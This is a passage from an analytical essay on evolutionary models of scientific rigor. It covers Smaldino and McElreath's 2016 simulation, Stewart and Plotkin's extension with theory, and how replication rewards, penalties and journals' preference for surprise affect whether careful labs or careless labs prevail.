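Theory must also improve the odds of choosing a true hypothesis by enough to make up for the true effects that careful labs miss. At V = 1, the true positives per study, pW, rise with effort only if b₁ is greater than γb₀. This condition is easy to meet when b₀ is 0.01. But suppose that half of a field's unaided guesses are right and theory could raise this to 60%. If the field's most careful labs miss more than one true effect in six, effort can only reduce output.

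The result also depends on the shape of the false positive curve. In the version of Smaldino and McElreath's model where power stays at 0.8, credit per study under the 2016 formula falls at every level of effort, even if labs can choose hypotheses as Stewart and Plotkin describe, with the share that are true ranging from 1% to 25%. The false positive rate there declines gradually and is still 27% at e = 10, so a lab that becomes more careful keeps losing false positives it could have published. In Stewart and Plotkin's version, with θ = 25, the rate drops from 100% to 8% between e = 1 and e = 2 and hardly changes after that. A lab beyond that drop has few false positives left to lose, so the gain from better hypotheses can outweigh the loss. Both curves are assumptions, and neither paper fits them to data from real labs. The two papers' conclusions therefore differ partly because of this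 choice of formula, as well as because of theory.

### Two stable outcomes

Stewart and Plotkin also analyzed the model using adaptive dynamics. They imagine a very large community in which every lab works the same way, and ask whether a lab that differs slightly would do better. If it would, the community moves in that direction until no small change helps. A community that can choose its hypotheses is bistable, meaning it has two stable outcomes, high rigor and low rigor, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. The starting points that lead to an outcome are called its basin of attraction.

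Low rigor is always one of the two. Stewart and Plotkin prove this by calculating what happens to a lab at e = 1, in a community without replication, that tries slightly harder. Its payoff changes at the rate

−B_N [η/ln 10 + b₀(γ − 1) + (1 − b₀)(θ − 1)²/θ]

where B_N is the payoff for publishing a novel result. The terms in brackets are the costs of extra effort in time, in true positives and in false positives. None of them can be negative, so trying harder always costs the lab something. The strength of the best available hypotheses, b₁, doesn't appear in the expression at all. A lab at e = 1 publishes every hypothesis it tests, so it has no use for better ones.

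The lab could also switch to replicating other labs' work. This changes its payoff in proportion to −(B_N − B_r), where B_N and B_r are the payoffs for publishing a novel result and a replication. Since every novel study at e = 1 is publishable, switching lowers the lab's payoff if B_N is greater than B_r and leaves it unchanged if they are equal. Stewart and Plotkin conclude that putting in little effort and publishing every result is probably stable in all fields.

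Which basin is larger depends on how one measures effort. Stewart and Plotkin report that the high-rigor basin is much larger for a broad range of parameters, but they plot effort as (e − 1)/e, which runs from 0 to 1. With the values in the table, the boundary between the basins lies at about e = 1.7, or 0.41 on their scale, so the high-rigor basin covers 59% of the scale. The same boundary corresponds to a false positive rate of only about 9%, and a community whose labs exceed that rate drifts towards reporting everything as true. Many fields nominally test at 5%, but selective reporting of analyses could push a field over 9% fairly easily.

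High rigor is also stable only against small changes. A careless lab at e = 1 publishes almost five times as much as a careful lab at e = 7 (1.00 against 0.21). Careless labs don't take over because labs in the model change their methods in small steps, and the first steps down from e = 7 reduce output. But if a lab already at e = 1 entered, say from another field with lower standards, it would outcompete the others and they would start copying it.

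How worrying this is depends on what outsiders can detect. Under Stewart and Plotkin's equations, with the table's values, a careless lab publishes more than a careful one at e = 7 only if its false positive rate is above about 16%. If journals or funders could recognize and exclude labs above that rate, high rigor would be both stable and the most productive way to work. They would not need to distinguish a lab at 5% from one at 10%, which is much harder.

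### How good methods and theory have to be

A field can sustain high rigor only if its methods and theory are good enough. Stewart and Plotkin find that with b₀ = 0.01, b₁ = 0.25 and no replication, high rigor is stable only if the lowest false positive rate that careful labs can reach, 1/θ, is at most 0.08. Above that, every starting point leads to low rigor. With stronger theory (b₁ = 0.5), high rigor remains stable for some values of 1/θ above 0.1. Better methods likewise let a field sustain high rigor with weaker theory.

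The equations reproduce the limit of 0.08 when η = 0.2 and γ = 1, and show how much it depends on γ. If the most careful labs miss a fifth of true effects (γ = 1.25), the limit on 1/θ falls to about 0.05. A field that tests at the conventional 5% level is then roughly at that limit, even if its researchers make no other errors.

The requirement on theory may be harder to meet. Effort must make a lab's hypotheses more likely to be true (b₁ > b₀), and some modelers doubt that labs can control this. In *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (2019), scientists choose their sample sizes, but the likelihood that their hypotheses are true depends only on the field. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, that means b₀ = b₁, and rigor decays.

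Others question whether theory is a good guide to experiments. The blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who studies how well people read different kinds of charts. The researcher could let a theory decide which charts to compare, or put all hunches aside and choose at random. The post discusses a preprint by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, who used simulated scientists to study whether theory-motivated experiments are good for science. Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge part of the difficulty. They write that a theoretical model that only restates its own assumptions doesn't help a lab tell strong hypotheses from weak ones and is wasted effort.

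Effort spent on choosing hypotheses could also spread through the community without making the published record more accurate, which would be worse than waste. Labs in this model earn credit for positive results, whether or not the hypotheses are true. They would therefore earn just as much credit from a theory that directed them to hypotheses their instruments tend to confirm for the wrong reasons, perhaps because the theory and the measurements share a mistaken assumption.

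### What replication adds, and what it can undo

In Stewart and Plotkin's runs with replication, a novel result earns 1 and a published replication earns 0.2, whatever its result. A lab gains 0.1 when another lab confirms its result and loses 100 when another lab tries to and fails. Without theory, these rewards and penalties didn't change the outcome, and labs became careless as they had in the 2016 model.

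Combined with theory, even a replication rate of 0.01 let high rigor survive with worse methods or weaker theory than without replication. In one set of simulations, labs became careless with theory alone, but adding replication at a rate of 0.1 reversed that outcome. The preprint gives 1/θ for these simulations as 0.04, which must be a misprint, because theory alone sustained rigor at that value and, according to the caption, θ differs between the two sets. The intended value was presumably above 0.08.

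An outside agency can also replicate a fixed share of published studies as a matter of policy. Stewart and Plotkin find that this can greatly enlarge the range of starting conditions from which labs evolve toward high rigor. The policy works better when each lab publishes fewer papers, because each paper is then more likely to be checked.

No amount of replication removes the low-rigor outcome, though. Stewart and Plotkin's model assumes that the agency has the same error rates as the labs it checks. In a community where every test comes out positive, every replication does too, so no lab is penalized. An agency with better methods than the labs' would presumably do more good, but the model doesn't cover that case.

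In a community that is already rigorous, replication can protect against a new lab that is careless from the start, a use the preprint doesn't discuss. Suppose labs are at e = 7 and the literature holds five papers for each active lab. By the model's equations, a lab that reports everything as true falls behind the others once the replication rate passes about 0.1. At that rate, each of its papers has less than a 1% chance of being checked, but the penalty for a failed replication is a hundred times the reward for publishing the paper. If the literature held 50 papers per lab, even the highest possible replication rate would be too low to make the careless lab fall behind.

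The results are less encouraging when labs decide for themselves how much to replicate. In the mathematical analysis, replication always disappears eventually if the penalty for failed replications is large. A stable mixture of replication and new work requires that labs gain, on average, from having their work replicated. With a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 100, replications would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time, which happens only where labs confirm nearly everything. Otherwise any mixture is unstable, because more replication makes new work less rewarding and so draws still more labs into replicating, while less replication has the opposite effect.

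A community that starts with too much replication can lose its high rigor. Because journals publish replications regardless of the outcome, a lab that only replicates gains nothing from the time it spends being careful, so selection on such labs always favors less effort. Stewart and Plotkin show that communities that begin with a lot of replication can evolve toward low rigor, after which replication disappears too.

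Generous rewards for replications could therefore backfire. At the high-rigor peak in the table, a novel study has about a 25% chance of producing a publishable result, so its average reward is 0.25. A replication is certain to be published, and its reward of 0.2 is only slightly lower. If that reward rose above 0.25, labs in a rigorous community would start switching to replications, and they would no longer get any reward for their care.

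The small difference in payoff may also explain why the simulations give milder results than the analysis. In simulations with theory, replication settled at a rate of around 0.1 and rigor survived. Selection against replication is weak in these simulations, and random changes in labs' habits keep reintroducing it. In Ventura's model, replicators persist because being rare gives them an advantage, which Stewart and Plotkin's labs don't have.

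### When a lab can cut back on testing alone

All of these results depend on the assumption that a single variable, e, sets a lab's effort both in choosing hypotheses and in testing them. A lab that puts more work into choosing hypotheses automatically tests them more carefully, and a lab can't cut back on testing without also getting worse hypotheses. The assumption is easy to miss because Wu and colleagues summarize the model as one in which labs can invest effort in theory as well as in publication, which sounds like two separate choices.

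Stewart and Plotkin don't analyze what happens if labs can set the two separately, but extending their equations is simple. Let c be the effort a lab puts into choosing hypotheses and e the effort it puts into testing them. Its output is

R = H(c, e) · [p(c)W(e) + (1 − p(c))α(e)]

where H is the number of studies completed, which falls as either kind of effort rises. Now hold c fixed and raise e a little. H falls, α falls, and W falls or stays the same. Nothing in the expression rises, because p no longer depends on e. Testing effort therefore reduces output at every level, however good the lab's hypotheses are, and selection drives it down to e = 1. There W and α are equal, so p drops out and choosing hypotheses carefully earns nothing either. Effort on theory then falls to its minimum too. The high-rigor outcome is gone, and every starting point leads to low rigor.

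The decline would start slowly. If a lab at the peak in the table cuts its testing effort from 7 to 6 without changing its hypotheses, its positive results per study rise by only 0.4%. If it cuts to 2, they rise by 10%, not counting the time it saves. Over one career, luck would matter far more than the cut from 7 to 6. For a while, the field could look like a success for theory, with well-motivated hypotheses, while its tests slowly got worse.

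A loose connection between effort on theory and effort on testing doesn't prevent this decline in rigor. Careful theorists may well tend to be careful experimenters, in which case selection for good theory would raise testing standards for a time. But as long as some labs can put less effort into testing without weakening their theory, those labs publish more. Testing effort will therefore fall to the minimum unless something makes it impossible, or at least disadvantageous, to do good theory without careful testing.

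There are reasons to expect some link between the effort a lab spends on choosing hypotheses and its rigor. A lab that bases new hypotheses on its own earlier findings is harmed by its false positives, because they lead it to hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Building a formal model can also force researchers to decide exactly what to measure. But the first reason is weaker when a lab takes its hypotheses from the wider literature, which is one of the ways Stewart and Plotkin suggest that labs find good ones. False positives in the literature make everybody's hypotheses worse, and the lab that published them suffers only a small part of the harm.

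A general argument from economics supports the same conclusion. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding people for easily measured tasks can draw their effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Liu and colleagues apply this to research, where authors may work on whatever gets a paper accepted and neglect difficult verification. Better hypotheses lead to more publications, which are easy to count, but referees have trouble judging how carefully a lab avoided false positives. Rewarding output would then shift effort from testing hypotheses to choosing them.

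In *The world of research has gone berserk*, Campbell and Gustafson (2018) modeled researchers who separately choose how likely their hypotheses are to be true and how much statistical power to give each study, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. If 10% of hypotheses are true and journals publish all positive results and nothing else, raising power from 55% to 85% requires more than twice the sample but raises the chance of publication only from 10% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, keeping power at 55% and raising the share of true hypotheses from 10% to 25% raises that chance to 17.5%. So even when careful testing produces more positive results, unlike in Stewart and Plotkin's model, researchers have a much stronger reason to improve their hypotheses than to increase power.

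In that situation, somebody other than the lab has to maintain testing standards. Campbell and Gustafson modeled a rule under which journals ask authors to justify their sample size and rarely publish studies with low power. In one typical setting, the share of published findings that were true rose from 66% to 79%, though published discoveries that had seemed very unlikely beforehand fell by a fifth. Such a rule works because editors can check a sample size, but they can't as easily check how many analyses a lab tried before reporting one. False positives from that practice are the main concern in the 2016 model.

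The reward for choosing hypotheses well also depends on what journals prefer to publish. Campbell and Gustafson also model journals that prefer surprising results, publishing a positive finding with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, where a larger m means a stronger preference for surprise. With the table's values and effort again treated as a single quantity, the high-rigor outcome in Stewart and Plotkin's equations barely survives at m = 1 and is gone at m = 3.

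## Whether testing riskier hypotheses favors or punishes rigor

A journal that prefers surprising results rewards labs for testing hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. A lab that tests many such hypotheses needs good methods to avoid being wrong most of the time, but it won't necessarily be rewarded for using them. Whether risk favors rigor depends on what "risk" means and on how much a false claim harms the lab that made it.

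### Three meanings of risk

A hypothesis has long odds if it is unlikely to be true before anyone tests it. In the models, a field whose hypotheses have long odds has a low base rate.

A project is a gamble if it will probably yield little but has a small chance of yielding a great deal. Testing an unlikely hypothesis is often a gamble, but testing a likely one can be too. Most physicists were confident that gravitational waves existed, yet trying to detect them was a gamble for decades because the instruments might never have become sensitive enough.

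Philosophers of science often use "risky" in a third sense. Karl Popper thought a theory gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Most people with a cold feel better within a week, so a useless cold remedy will pass a test that requires only that. A test that requires overnight recovery is much more demanding.

In the models, a demanding test is one with a low false positive rate. In the 2016 model, a positive result from the careful lab (e = 75) is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, compared with 1.2 times for the careless lab (e = 1). Demanding tests are therefore a form of rigor, and selection on positive results works against them. Long odds and gambles are separate from rigor, because a lab can take on either with careful or careless methods.

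### Long odds in the two-lab comparison

The 2016 model assumes that one hypothesis in ten is true, but nobody knows the real rate. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, use the same value and call it speculative. For treatments that have already reached phase III clinical trials, they put the rate closer to one in two. Smaldino and colleagues think it may be as high as one in ten in some fields and much lower in others, although some researchers told them that their own rate was substantially higher.

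The table varies the base rate in the two-lab comparison and keeps all other values the same. The last three columns add a penalty for error. A false claim still earns its author one point when it is published, but the author later loses c points. These figures are calculated from the 2016 equations and do not appear in any of the papers.

| Base rate | Careless lab's lead, no charge | Charge at which the labs are even | Charge at which e = 75 earns the most | Charge at which the careful lab earns nothing |
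|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.47 | 3.07 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 18.6 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Without a penalty, testing riskier hypotheses puts the careful lab at a greater disadvantage. When the base rate of true hypotheses falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the share of its studies that come out positive drops from 42.5% to under 6%, because it correctly finds nothing in most of them. The careless lab's share drops only from 73% to 67%, because its tests barely distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

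Testing safer hypotheses doesn't protect rigor either. Even if every hypothesis were true, the careless lab would lead by 1.6 to 1 because it works faster. Evolutionary simulations show the same pattern. Smaldino and colleagues repeated their analyses with a base rate of 0.5 and got qualitatively similar results, though with fewer false discoveries. Stewart and Plotkin's labs became careless whether 1% or 25% of hypotheses were true, unless effort could improve those odds.

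A charge can reverse the effect of long odds. With a charge of c points, a lab's average credit per study is

g(e) = bW − (c − 1)(1 − b)α

At c = 1, the charge exactly cancels what a false claim earned. Only true positives count, and the careless lab leads by 1.6 to 1 at every base rate. If the charge is smaller, long odds still help the careless lab. At half a point per false claim, for example, its lead grows from 2.2 at a base rate of 0.5 to 16.5 at 0.01. Above one point, each false claim is a net loss, and the careless lab makes more of them as the odds get longer. The two labs are even at

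c = 1 + 0.47 · b/(1 − b)

which approaches 1 as the base rate falls. So long odds favor rigor only where false claims cost their authors something, and in this model the cost has to be more than the claims earned. These are average charges. If other researchers expose only one false claim in ten, each exposure has to cost ten times as much.

A charge that makes the two labs earn the same isn't enough to keep rigor high, because a lab with moderate effort would earn more than either, as it did with credit for negative results. The table's fourth column shows the charge at which the careful lab's level of effort earns more than any other. That charge also falls as the hypotheses become less likely to be true.

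The last column shows that a charge can be too high. At a base rate of 0.01, even the careful lab publishes about six false positives for every true positive, so a charge above 1.16 makes it lose points on the average study. Labs could then get ahead by doing fewer studies or by switching to safer hypotheses. Unless it is set very precisely, a charge that protects rigor when hypotheses are unlikely to be true could also drive researchers away from testing them.

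### Long odds and sample size

In the 2016 model, more careful work lowers the false positive rate without changing statistical power. Braganza's *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* shows that testing hypotheses that are unlikely to be true also discourages labs from collecting enough data to detect real effects. Scientists in his model earn grant money for each positive result, pay for each observation and choose the most profitable sample size, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%.

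A larger sample increases the chance of a positive result only when the hypothesis is true. Suppose a publication brings in enough funding for 200 pairs of observations, and the effect, if real, is half a standard deviation. By standard power formulas, raising power from 50% to 80% takes about 32 more pairs. If half of all hypotheses are true, the extra publications fund 30 pairs, which is almost enough, but if only one in ten is true, they fund 6.

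In Braganza's example with these values, the most profitable sample size stays at the minimum the model allows until 30% to 40% of hypotheses are true, and then grows quickly. Most fields should therefore have either very low or fairly high statistical power. Larger effects or more money per publication can make adequate sample sizes profitable even when fairly few hypotheses are true.

Scientists who can choose both how risky a hypothesis to test and how large a sample to use may choose badly on both. Higginson and Munafò (2016), quoted in *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017), concluded that current incentives make it rational to spend almost all research effort on underpowered exploratory studies. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* proposes publishing a negative result if the study had enough data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Braganza tested this policy in his model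 and found that it improved outcomes under almost all the conditions he modeled. Unlike rewarding every negative result, the policy gives scientists a reason to collect larger samples, even when most of their hypotheses are false.

### When selection favors gambles

The average payoff of a risky strategy can be misleading, because the most successful labs have the most influence on the next generation. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor 2019) adapted the 2016 simulation to study this. Each of 100 labs starts with an equal chance of being conservative or risk-taking. A conservative lab's project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one point if it does. A successful risky project earns between 2 and 20 points, depending on the simulation, but each risk-taking lab has its own success rate, which is well below 80% and often zero. The simulation does not include effort or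 false results.

In one set of simulations, a successful risky project earned 10 points. Risk-taking labs averaged about 0.5 points per round at the start, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs, yet each type took over about equally often. When the reward was nearly 16 points, the averages were equal and risk-taking labs took over every time. The luckiest or most gifted risk-takers earned more than any conservative lab, and their students spread risk-taking.

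In O'Connor's model, stronger competition made risk-taking more common. O'Connor contrasts this with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition makes science more conservative. Both effects could occur together, since individual scientists may respond to competition by playing safe while selection favors the few who take risks. O'Connor also warns that the model leaves out how little time young researchers have to publish before they need a job.

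The advantage of risky research depends on whether students can repeat their supervisor's success. A student can learn to document another species of salamander, but Einstein's students could not learn to make discoveries like his. O'Connor therefore varied the probability that a new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one at random. With a reward of 7 points, risk-taking spread more often as this probability rose, and conservative labs tended to win when it was low. By O'Connor's formula, the best risk-takers in these simulations succeed 18% of the time and earn about 1.26 points per round. Students who inherit that rate do better than conservative labs, but those who draw a new rate earn about 0.36 points on average.

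Funders may also hold risk-takers back. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win funding than others, even if their papers were highly cited. In O'Connor's model, poor funding would lower the success rates of risk-taking labs, so such labs would be less likely to spread.

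The model doesn't show whether testing riskier hypotheses favors careful methods, but its main mechanism creates a problem for penalties on false claims. If false claims are rarely exposed but heavily penalized when they are, using careless methods is also a gamble. O'Connor notes that something similar happened in the 2016 simulations, where some careless labs never faced the consequences of failed replications and their methods spread.

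The two-lab comparison shows how large this effect can be. At a base rate of 0.1, suppose other researchers expose one false claim in a hundred, and each exposure subtracts 200 points. The average penalty is then 2 points per false claim, and over 100 time steps the careful lab gains about 2 points on average while the careless lab loses about 52. But the careless lab makes about 60 false claims in that time, and there is a 55% chance that nobody exposes any of them, in which case it finishes with about 68 points. If selection copies the best of ten labs and five of them are careless, the winner will almost always be a careless lab that escaped exposure. A high average penalty therefore protects rigor only if exposure is common enough that few careless labs escape it.

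### Why rewarding hard work discourages gambles

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), Gross and Bergstrom model researchers who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. By "effort" they mean hard work, which leaves researchers less leisure but makes a publishable result more likely. Effort in the 2016 model is almost the opposite, because it reduces the number of publishable results.

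The scientific community wants to encourage both hard work and risk-taking, but it sees only the results. A researcher with nothing to publish may have tried something difficult or may have done very little. If the community rewarded failure as much as success, researchers would have no reason to work hard. So it has to reward publications more, which discourages risky projects because they fail more often.

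In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, r is the probability that a project produces nothing publishable even with full effort. The average value of a published result is also r, so riskier projects are worth more when they succeed. With full effort, a project's expected value is r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r = 0.5. But under the reward system that researchers would choose for themselves, they take less risk and put in less effort, and the expected value falls to about 0.203. Much larger rewards for major discoveries could bring it back to 0.25, but researchers would be worse off because their livelihoods would depend more on luck.

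Gross and Bergstrom prove that researchers take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. When effort also affects the value of published results, they show the same outcome in a numerical example but don't prove it in general. The problem disappears if the community can observe effort, even if it can't observe risk, because it can then reward everyone who works hard equally, whatever they find.

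The model doesn't include false results, so it can't show directly whether risk favors rigor. But care, like hard work, is difficult for outsiders to observe. If they could observe it, they could reward a careful study of an unlikely hypothesis even when it found nothing, and the careful lab would be at less of a disadvantage. Registered reports partly allow this. Gross and Bergstrom think these reports may make some risky research safer for scientists, but warn that reviewers may reject plans based on ideas outside the mainstream.

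### What a preference for surprise does

Journals can also favor surprise when they choose among finished studies. In *Publish or Perish*, Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) simulated how this affects the published record. The simulated scientists try to learn the success rates of 30 options, like the arms of a slot machine. In each generation, ten scientists each make ten trials and honestly report on the one option whose results would change the published record most. Journals publish a fifth of the reports, and can give more or less weight to the amount of data, how surprising a report is and whether it is positive.

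After 15 generations, the published record was less accurate when journals gave more weight to surprise. An option that works half the time will sometimes succeed in four trials out of four, and a journal that favors surprise will prefer that report to a more typical one. Favoring positive results also reduced accuracy, although a slight preference for them did less damage than a slight preference for surprise. Giving more weight to the amount of data made little difference, perhaps because no report could include more than ten trials.

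This shows that a preference for surprise can harm the record even when everyone is honest and nobody's methods change. Other work is more favorable to surprise. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) starts from Frankel and Kasy's (2022) result that publishing the most surprising findings is best if researchers' incentives don't matter. The disagreement is partly about aims. Frankel and Kasy care about how much a publication improves its readers' decisions, and a result that changes nobody's mind doesn't improve any decisions. Mancoridis and colleagues measure the accuracy of a record that scientists take at face value. When researchers can manipulate their results, the best policy in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* includes publishing some unsurprising findings and knowingly tolerating some biased studies.

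If methods can change, a premium for surprising hypotheses is likely to help careless labs most. In the two-lab comparison, when the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the careless lab loses 9% of its positive results and the careful lab loses 86%. The move would be worthwhile for the careless lab if journals valued each surprising result about 10% more than an ordinary one, but the careful lab would need them to value it more than seven times as highly.

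### The closest thing to a model in which risk helps

There appears to be no published evolutionary model in which riskier hypotheses by themselves let rigorous labs win. Campbell and Gustafson's model comes closest, but its researchers choose strategies based on how many publications they expect and do not inherit methods.

In their model, a stronger preference for surprise usually makes published findings less reliable. In one comparison using the usual 5% significance threshold, raising m from 1 to 6 lowered the share of published findings that were true from 76% to 35%. But breakthroughs, which they define as true published findings that beforehand had less than a 5% chance of being true, became about four times as common.

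The preference for surprise is more useful if journals also lower the threshold to 0.5%. In another comparison, with m = 3, the stricter threshold raised the share of published findings that were true from 66% to 97% but cut the number of breakthroughs by about two thirds. Raising m to 6 then more than doubled the number of breakthroughs, and 93% of published findings were still true.

The stricter significance threshold makes it hard to publish by relying on false positives. Researchers can respond by testing safer hypotheses or by increasing their statistical power. If journals prefer surprising results, safer hypotheses are harder to publish, so increasing power is the better choice. The preference for riskier hypotheses then favors this one part of rigor, but only because the threshold already controls the false positive rate.

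A lab that keeps trying analyses until one passes the threshold can avoid collecting a larger sample. If journals can't detect this, the lab will publish more than its careful rivals, and a preference for surprising results will widen its lead.

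## Whether valuing replication makes careful methods win

Editors can't see how many analyses a lab tried before one worked, but another lab can repeat the study and see whether the result appears again. Few labs do this. *The role of replication studies in ecology* cites estimates that direct replications make up 1% of published studies in psychology, 0.1% in education and 0.023% in ecology. More replication would expose more errors, but careful labs benefit only if careless labs lose more from being exposed than they gain from being careless.

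### The 2016 replication experiments

Smaldino and McElreath added replication to the simulation in which power stays at 0.8 and effort evolves from a starting level of 75. Each lab had a second heritable trait, the share of its studies that were replications, which began at 1%. To replicate, a lab picked a finding at random from the literature. Journals always published the replication, which earned the replicating lab half a point whatever the result. If the replication confirmed the finding, the original lab gained a tenth of a point. If it failed, the original lab lost 100 points, a hundred times what the finding had earned.

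Smaldino and McElreath chose these values to favor replication and admit the penalty may look unrealistically harsh. Effort fell to its minimum anyway, while the average share of replications rose slowly to about 8%. They then fixed the share at 25% or 50% of all studies, far above anything in real science. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

To find out why, they built a simpler version without evolution, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. The labs worked for ten time steps without replication and then for 100 more with it. When replication was common enough, the average careful lab scored higher than the average careless one. But the highest scores still belonged to careless labs that happened to publish no false positives or whose false positives nobody checked. In the full model, the highest-scoring labs are the most likely to pass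 on their methods. Smaldino and McElreath conclude that some careless labs will always avoid being caught unless other labs replicate every published study several times.

Luck may be only part of the explanation, because any given result in the full model is also very unlikely to be checked. Replicators choose among as many as a million published results. If half of all studies are replications and every lab is careful, the 100 labs run about 31 replications per time step, or about 3,100 during one lab's expected lifespan. Once the literature is full, the chance that anyone replicates a given result in that time is about 0.3%. A 100-point penalty then lowers a lab's score by about 0.3 points on average for each false finding, while publishing the finding earned the lab a full point. So if the program follows the paper's description, carelessness eventually benefits the average lab too, not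 just the lucky ones. The simpler version had fewer than 150 findings to check when replication began, so replicators caught far more of its careless labs.

The 2016 result is therefore weaker evidence against replication than it looks. It shows that harsh penalties fail when replications are spread across a huge literature, but not that the same penalties would fail if replicators concentrated on recent work.

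### What the reimplementation found

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) checked whether the simulation's results could be reproduced. Kohrt's team wrote a new program in a different programming language, using the original paper's description but not its code. Smaldino and McElreath joined only later, to discuss the results. The new program reproduced the patterns in four of the five figures of simulation results, and in two of them the final values were within 1% of the originals.

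The exception was the run in which labs' replication rates could evolve. The share of replications, which had risen slowly to 8% in the original, climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 time steps in the new program and then fell again. The difference came from a coding error in the original, which always used the starting rate of 1% to determine whether a lab would replicate. A lab's inherited rate could mutate but had no effect on what the lab did. The rate still rose slowly in the 2016 figure because the program kept it from going below zero, which blocked many downward changes but hardly any upward ones.

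Effort still collapsed, so the conclusion stands, but Kohrt and colleagues traced the early decline to a different cause, the labs' move to replication. A careful lab earns half a point for every replication, while a new study has a 12.5% chance of earning a point. Replicating therefore yields about four times as many points on average, and since journals publish every replication, the labs that do them fastest score highest. Under the 2016 equations, ignoring penalties, new studies again yield more points than replications only once effort has dropped to about 3.6. By then, labs report nearly half of all false hypotheses as true.

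Proposals to value replication can reward the people who replicate, penalize authors whose results fail to replicate, or withhold credit from a result until someone has confirmed it. The 2016 model combined the first two, and the corrected run suggests that they can work against each other.

### Paying replicators

Most current proposals are of this kind. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) recommends that journals publish more replications and that researchers cite them more. It also describes schemes such as short replication reports in leading journals and the Replication Games, workshops where teams replicate studies and publish jointly.

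Hüffmeier and Kühner (2024), in *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, go further by proposing that journals choose important new findings from their own pages and publicly invite other researchers to replicate them. Applicants would submit a plan, and the journal would commit to publishing the results of the first plan it accepts, whatever they are. Publishers could add a grant of perhaps €3,000 per study. The aim would be about one replication for every five original findings. Nobody has tried the scheme, and Hüffmeier and Kühner want journals to test it before adopting it widely.

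Rewarding replication should increase the number of replications. Ventura showed that replicators can also persist because competition favors the rarer kind of researcher. But the reward by itself doesn't affect the labs that produced the original findings. If a failed replication brings no penalty for the original lab, the careless lab keeps its lead of 8.7 to 1.

The replicators also need a reason to be careful. With guaranteed publication and no check on quality, the fastest replicators benefit most. But a careless replicator confirms two thirds of the false findings it tests, while a careful one confirms 5%. Rewarding replicators for each study they complete could therefore lead journals to publish many confirmations of false results. The marketplaces have a partial safeguard, because reviewers would judge each replicator's methods before any data are collected. They could reject a sample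 that is too small, though they might not notice careless execution. Hüffmeier and Kühner themselves worry that applicants would prepare their plans carelessly in order to be first.

They also discuss a proposal that authors replicate their own experiments after a journal provisionally accepts the paper. This is easy to organize, but a careless lab would be checking its own work. In the two-lab comparison, suppose each lab must repeat every positive result itself, with its usual methods, and can publish only results that are positive twice. The careless lab's lead falls only from 8.7 to about 7.5.

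### How large a penalty would have to be

Penalties affect the original authors directly. To see how large they would have to be, let ρ be the probability that another lab replicates a given paper, and let C be the penalty for a failed replication, measured in papers. (The replication rate in the 2016 model is something else, the share of labs' studies that are replications.) If a lab publishes N papers per unit of time, of which F would fail a replication, its net credit is

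N − ρCF

A replication of a true finding fails 20% of the time, because replicators have a power of 0.8. A replication of a false finding fails 95% of the time if the replicators are careful, but only 33% of the time if they are careless. With careful replicators, F is 0.037 for the careful lab and 0.586 for the careless one. The careful lab comes out ahead if

ρC > (0.680 − 0.078) / (0.586 − 0.037) ≈ 1.1

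With careless replicators, the values of F are 0.019 and 0.216, and the threshold rises to about 3.1. None of the papers reports these figures or those in the table. They are calculated from the 2016 equations, without the small bonus for confirmed findings.

| Papers replicated | Replicators | Penalty needed, in papers | Chance that a careless lab never has a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
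| 1% | Careful | 110 | 56% |
| 1% | Careless | 306 | 81% |
| 10% | Careful | 11 | 0.2% |
| 10% | Careless | 31 | 11% |

The last column covers 100 time steps. When replicators check 1% of papers, more than half of careless labs avoid the penalty, so even a penalty of 110 papers won't stop the best of them from spreading their methods. When careful replicators check 10%, almost no careless lab avoids it. Raising the replication rate is therefore much more effective than raising the penalty by the same factor, although both have the same effect on the average.

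In a community that is already careless, replicators miss most false findings, so the penalty must be almost three times as large, and more of the careless labs escape it. This is also why replication could not remove the low-rigor outcome in Stewart and Plotkin's model.

The penalties in the table only make the two labs equal, which again isn't enough to keep rigor high. With careful replicators, ρC must reach about 1.23 before an effort of 75 earns the most.

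Penalties of this size would also ruin some careful labs. A careful lab publishes about 8 papers in its lifetime. If replicators check 10% of papers and do it well, the lab has a 31% chance of at least one failed replication, and a single failure subtracts 11 papers' worth of credit. More than a quarter of those failures would involve true findings that the replicators missed. Smaldino and McElreath advise against harsh penalties partly for this reason. They add that replication is hardly possible in some fields, such as those that depend on large clinical samples or historical data.

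Real replications may miss true effects more often than the model assumes. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* argues that significant findings can replicate poorly even without selective reporting. Replicators who aim for a given power will on average fall short of it, even if the original estimates are unbiased. If their real power were 50%, nearly half of the careful lab's findings that failed to replicate would be true. A fair penalty would have to depend on a pattern of failures across several papers, which requires many more replications per lab.

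Targeting influential papers could reduce the number of replications needed. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* argues that only a small part of the literature strongly influences later research and investment, so a modest number of replications could do a lot of good if they focused on that part. Targeting could also change selection. If a tenth of papers brought in nearly all the credit, replicators could check 10% of those papers while checking only 1% of papers overall, and the penalty needed for each would fall to about 11 times what the paper had earned. But this works only where employers and funders reward influence. If they count papers instead, a careless lab can succeed by publishing results that nobody replicates.

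### Withholding credit until a result is confirmed

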